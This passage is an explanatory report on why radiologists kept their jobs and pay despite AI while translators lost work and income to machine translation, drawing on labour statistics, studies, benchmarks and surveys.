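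The students who avoided radiology probably didn't cause the shortage of radiologists, at least in the United States, where programmes have filled nearly all of their training posts in recent years. Other students took the places. In the cobweb model of computer science graduates, by contrast, fewer applicants mean fewer graduates. Where the number of posts is fixed, fear of AI mainly changes who enters the profession.

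### Radiologists' jobs and pay since 2016

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, who told Fortune of a "huge shortage". Fortune reports that radiologists' pay averaged about $571,000 in 2025. Deena Mousa wrote in Works in Progress (2025) that US programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts that year, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group that uses a lot of AI, had 400 radiologists at its Minnesota site in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

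The 10% increase in radiologists roughly matches the growth in total US employment over the same period, so their share of all jobs has hardly changed. Headcount also responds slowly to changes in demand because training takes so long. Most radiologists working in 2026 had already qualified or started training when Hinton spoke. Vacancies and pay are better evidence, because both would have fallen quickly if hospitals had started needing fewer radiologists.

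The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years. That is about 0.8% a year, slightly slower than in the past decade. The forecast covers supply, which depends on training posts and retirements, so it can't show how many radiologists hospitals will want in 2055.

### Why hospitals still needed radiologists

Most AI tools that hospitals bought after 2016 were image classifiers, not generative AI. A classifier answers one narrow question, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and doesn't write a report or discuss the case. Radiologists' experience up to about 2025 is therefore a poor test of what chatbots or their successors will do to a profession.

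Radiologists also spend only part of their time reading images, 36% in a 2012 study of three hospitals that Mousa cites. If software halved the reading time and nothing else changed, each scan would take 18% less of a radiologist's time, and 22% more scans would keep every radiologist as busy as before. Even if software did all of the reading, 56% more scans would be enough.

One Mayo Clinic radiologist saves 15 to 30 minutes per kidney image with an AI tool that she helped to create, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). But Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford University's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that tools for detecting disease and sorting urgent cases can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which alerts are false.

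False alerts can outnumber correct ones when few patients have the disease. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have it, and a tool catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy patients. The radiologist gets 59 alerts, of which 50 are false. The radiologist still has to look at the other 941 scans, because the tool missed one patient with the disease.

Classifiers also tended to do worse in new hospitals than in tests. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. On new images from those systems, it ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time. On images from a third system, this fell to 82%. About a third of the X-rays from one of the original systems showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so the model had partly learned to predict pneumonia by recognising the hospital,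 which didn't help elsewhere.

Law and insurance gave hospitals another reason to keep a doctor involved. US federal rules require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, and Mousa reports that some malpractice insurers cover only diagnoses that a doctor has reviewed. These requirements guarantee radiologists some work but not a fixed amount, because a doctor who only confirms the software's findings could review many more scans a day.

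Demand for scans also grew. Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2025) estimated that Americans had about 93 million CT examinations in 2023, roughly 30% more than in 2007, or about 1.6% growth a year. That is faster than the recent growth in the number of radiologists, and CT scans now contain many more images. The growth in scanning continues to cause shortages. In *Addressing Radiology’s Workforce Crisis*, Siddiqui (2026) describes "burgeoning imaging volumes" and too few radiologists, though he heads an imaging AI company and so has a reason to stress the problem. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) cites a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Because technologists operate the scanners and don't interpret the images, this is evidence of demand for scans rather than for radiologists.

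Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed. Growth in demand is the best documented, but most of it had nothing to do with AI. In the law firm example, a lower price brings in more clients, whereas demand for radiologists' work grew mainly because populations aged and doctors found more uses for scans.

### How the newest models read scans

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a generative model that drafts a full radiology report from a patient's images, earlier scans and medical history. According to the paper, most previous models of this type handled only one kind of image, usually the chest X-ray, and developers rarely tested them on the exams that human radiologists must pass. Because the paper comes from the system's developer, it is better evidence of what such tools are designed to do than of how they perform in a busy hospital.

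Independent tests of general-purpose models have concentrated on difficult cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five AI models on 50 cases that an expert should be able to diagnose from the images. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%. These results are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about current models. GPT-5 also trailed the trainees by only 15 percentage points, or seven or eight cases.

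A newer test shows that AI systems still struggle with difficult scans. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading systems 32 real patients' cases, most of which the researchers keep secret so that companies can't train on them. Experts graded the answers against what had happened to each patient. The researchers found that the models "stop reading an image at the first finding". A model might, for example, report an obvious fracture and overlook a second one. Radiologists also make this mistake, which they call "satisfaction of search", but they are trained to keep looking.

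The researchers picked each case because it contained something known to mislead a reader who relies on familiar patterns. The models' failures therefore don't show how often they would be wrong on a normal day, when most scans are routine. But a hospital that wanted to do without radiologists would need a system that also handles unusual cases, or at least flags them for human review.

Trainees may feel the effects of better models first, as young workers have in other occupations exposed to AI. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) points out that earlier inventions such as CT gave radiologists more to interpret, while AI has started to do the interpreting. Wu argues that doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. That is a reason to keep training people to read scans, even if a machine later reads most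 of them.

### Machine translation before ChatGPT

Translation has a longer history of automation. Researchers demonstrated a translating computer in 1954, but a sceptical official American report in 1966 led to deep cuts in funding. Google Translate made free translation widely available in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes of the University of Oxford compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that employment of translators and interpreters grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate faster. A rise of one percentage point in its use was associated with about 0.7 points less growth in translators' jobs, according to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025). In an essay on the study, Frey estimates that about 28,000 more jobs would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023. The US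 government counted just under 80,000 jobs for translators and interpreters in 2023, so by this estimate the profession was about a quarter smaller than it would have been, though it still grew for most of the period.

Comparing places can mislead if they differ in other ways, so Llanos-Paredes and Frey also used an instrumental variable. This method relies only on differences in Google Translate use that should have no other connection with translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where machine translation should have no effect. Both checks supported the original result.

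The most common objection is that the study measured use by how often people in each area searched for Google Translate. The translation software company wxrks argues that ordinary people make these searches to read web pages, while large companies buy translation through long-term contracts with agencies. A translator in Ohio can also work for a client in New York, so local searches may be a weak measure of local demand. But if searches were unrelated to the market for translators, the study should have found no relationship. A poor measure usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, so the direction of the result is more convincing than the figure of 28,000.

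Data on actual purchases are consistent with this. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* studies an online freelance marketplace in 2016 and 2017, when Google's translations suddenly improved after it switched to neural networks. The number of translation jobs given to people fell, both in total and for individual translators. Because the improvement was sudden and came from outside the marketplace, its effect is easier to separate from other causes than the effect of a gradual trend would be.

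Frey also reports that the revenue of the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. US consumer prices rose by about 18% over those years, so revenue fell by about 6% after inflation, which doesn't suggest that demand made up for automation. Agencies also keep part of the revenue and spend some of it on software, so not all of it reaches translators.

### Translators' jobs and rates since ChatGPT

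In the first survey results after ChatGPT's release, translators already reported losing work and income to generative AI. In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, asked its members about the technology. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had lost work because of it, 43% said it had reduced their income, and 77% expected it to do so in the future. These figures may be too high, because people who had lost work had more reason to reply. They also may not apply to those who translate manuals or contracts, because many of the union's translators work on books.

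Employment has since moved in the same direction. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' and interpreters' share of US employment has fallen by almost 20% from its peak, mostly in the past five years, and that their typical pay is consistently below the average for all workers for the first time. These figures leave out freelancers, who have probably fared worse. New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

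The fall may also have been steeper among people who translate text than the US figures show, because those figures include interpreters, who translate speech. If translators made up half of the combined group and interpreters' share of employment had stayed the same, a 20% fall overall would mean a 40% fall for translators. European companies that specialise in interpreting and other voice work were reportedly thriving in 2025. However, Thompson (2026), in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, describes heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout among staff at the American company LanguageLine Solutions.

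The job has changed for many of the remaining translators. Agencies increasingly run a text through a machine and pay a person to correct the result, which the industry calls post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and cut this to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing. If a minute of video used to take him ten minutes to translate, he would now have to finish it in three to earn the same $30 an hour. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, reported cuts of about 50% in per-word rates.

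Some translators say that careful post-editing is harder than translating because they have to check every sentence against the original. Many experienced translators refuse to do it, and less skilled people take their place. A few individuals' accounts can't show how far rates have fallen overall, but surveys also show that the work has shifted. In the European Language Industry Survey 2025 (ELIS Research, 2025), both companies and freelancers said they use machine translation in more than half of their professional work, and almost a quarter of freelancers were considering giving up freelancing. ELIS Research warns that its data are opinions and partly reflect the mood of the market.

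Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, found similar results in Canada at the end of 2025. About 29% of those who answered were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, 53% were not, and 18% were undecided. Only 175 of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association completed the survey. Nearly half of those who reported their experience had worked for more than 20 years, so some may have been close to retirement anyway.

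Beginning translators in Quebec could also find it harder to get started. Of the 48 respondents who could supervise a student placement, 13 were no longer willing to and another 10 were less willing than before. Trainees used to practise on simple texts, which clients now give to machines. Translators in Quebec must complete a placement to become certified, so a shortage of supervisors would limit entry even if some clients still wanted human translators.

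The decline is less clear in China. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' jobs?"; 樊, 2026) quotes industry figures that put the country's translation workforce at about 6.87 million, still growing by 0.9% a year. Companies there deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks without human help and have people correct a machine's draft in another 40%. The industry's output fell in 2025, but the official total excludes technology companies that sell AI translation, so total spending on translation may have risen while translators received less of it.

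### What the expertise model gets right about translators

Translators' falling pay fits Autor and Thompson's model of expertise, which predicts lower pay and easier entry when a machine takes over a job's expert tasks. The Financial Times describes both in translation. Finding the right words in another language was the expert part of the job. Correcting a machine's draft probably takes less skill, and agencies pay less for it.

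But the model also predicts more jobs in that case, whereas translators' share of US employment has fallen, possibly because demand grew too little. In 2023, Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reported that machine translation checked by a person cost about 40% less than ordinary translation, and that some customers translated more as a result. At that discount, customers would have to buy 67% more translation to keep their total spending the same.

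Another possible reason is that some clients no longer need anyone to check machine translations. The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping post-editing because they are satisfied with the machine's output. Then, however much more text is translated because of lower prices, translators get no extra work. This is close to Autor and Thompson's second scenario, in which it no longer matters which tasks a machine takes over first.

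### Which differences between the two professions matter

| | Radiologists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work automated | Reading images took about a third of their time, and doctors still check the software | Machine translation plays a part in over half of professional work in Europe |
| Licensing | Only doctors may do much of the work | Anyone may do most of the work |
| Liability for mistakes | Doctors, hospitals and their insurers | Often the client who publishes or relies on the text |
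| Buyers' tolerance of error | Low | High for a product page, low for a contract |
| Demand | More scans and too few radiologists | More translated text, but less paid work for people |
| Employment | Mostly employees or partners | About half are freelancers in the European and Quebec surveys |

The explanation with the strongest evidence is the share of work automated. The marketplace study and the American comparison both found less work for translators after machine translation improved or spread. No equivalent study exists for radiologists, but their tools did less of the job, and less reliably, than machine translation did. This alone could explain why the two professions fared so differently.

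Licensing is a plausible explanation, but much less evidence supports it. Radiologists in the countries studied are all licensed doctors, so there is no unlicensed group to compare them with. Quebec's translators show that a professional title isn't enough. About 92% of those surveyed are certified, but the law reserves only the title "certified translator" for them, so clients can still give the work to someone without the title or to a machine.

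The risk of costly mistakes seems to do more to keep a person involved than to keep up that person's pay. In the Chinese report, the head of a translation school says no reputable publisher would print a machine translation without human work on it, and in 2023 buyers in general still paid for people where errors were expensive. Yet rates for legal and financial texts also fell by about half, according to the translator who works on them. A client may insist that somebody check a translated contract and still pay that person much less than a translator used to get. Hospitals could eventually cut radiologists' pay in the same way, but while radiologists are so scarce, any hospital that tried would probably lose them to another.

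Freelancing probably affects how fast a profession shrinks more than whether it shrinks. A company can stop sending work to a freelancer without dismissing anyone, and Bowker and Rodrigues note that companies may cut outsourced work first. But the fall in translators' share of US employment occurred among employees. The Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's largest employer of translators, also plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030.

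Comparing these two professions cannot show how much each of the six differences matters, because all six favour radiologists. Radiology may soon provide a better test, because software that drafts a complete report would remove one of the differences and leave the others in place. If such software becomes reliable and radiologists' pay and vacancies hold up, licensing, liability or demand must be protecting them. A fall in pay and vacancies while the law still requires a doctor's signature would mean that this requirement protects radiologists less than they had hoped.
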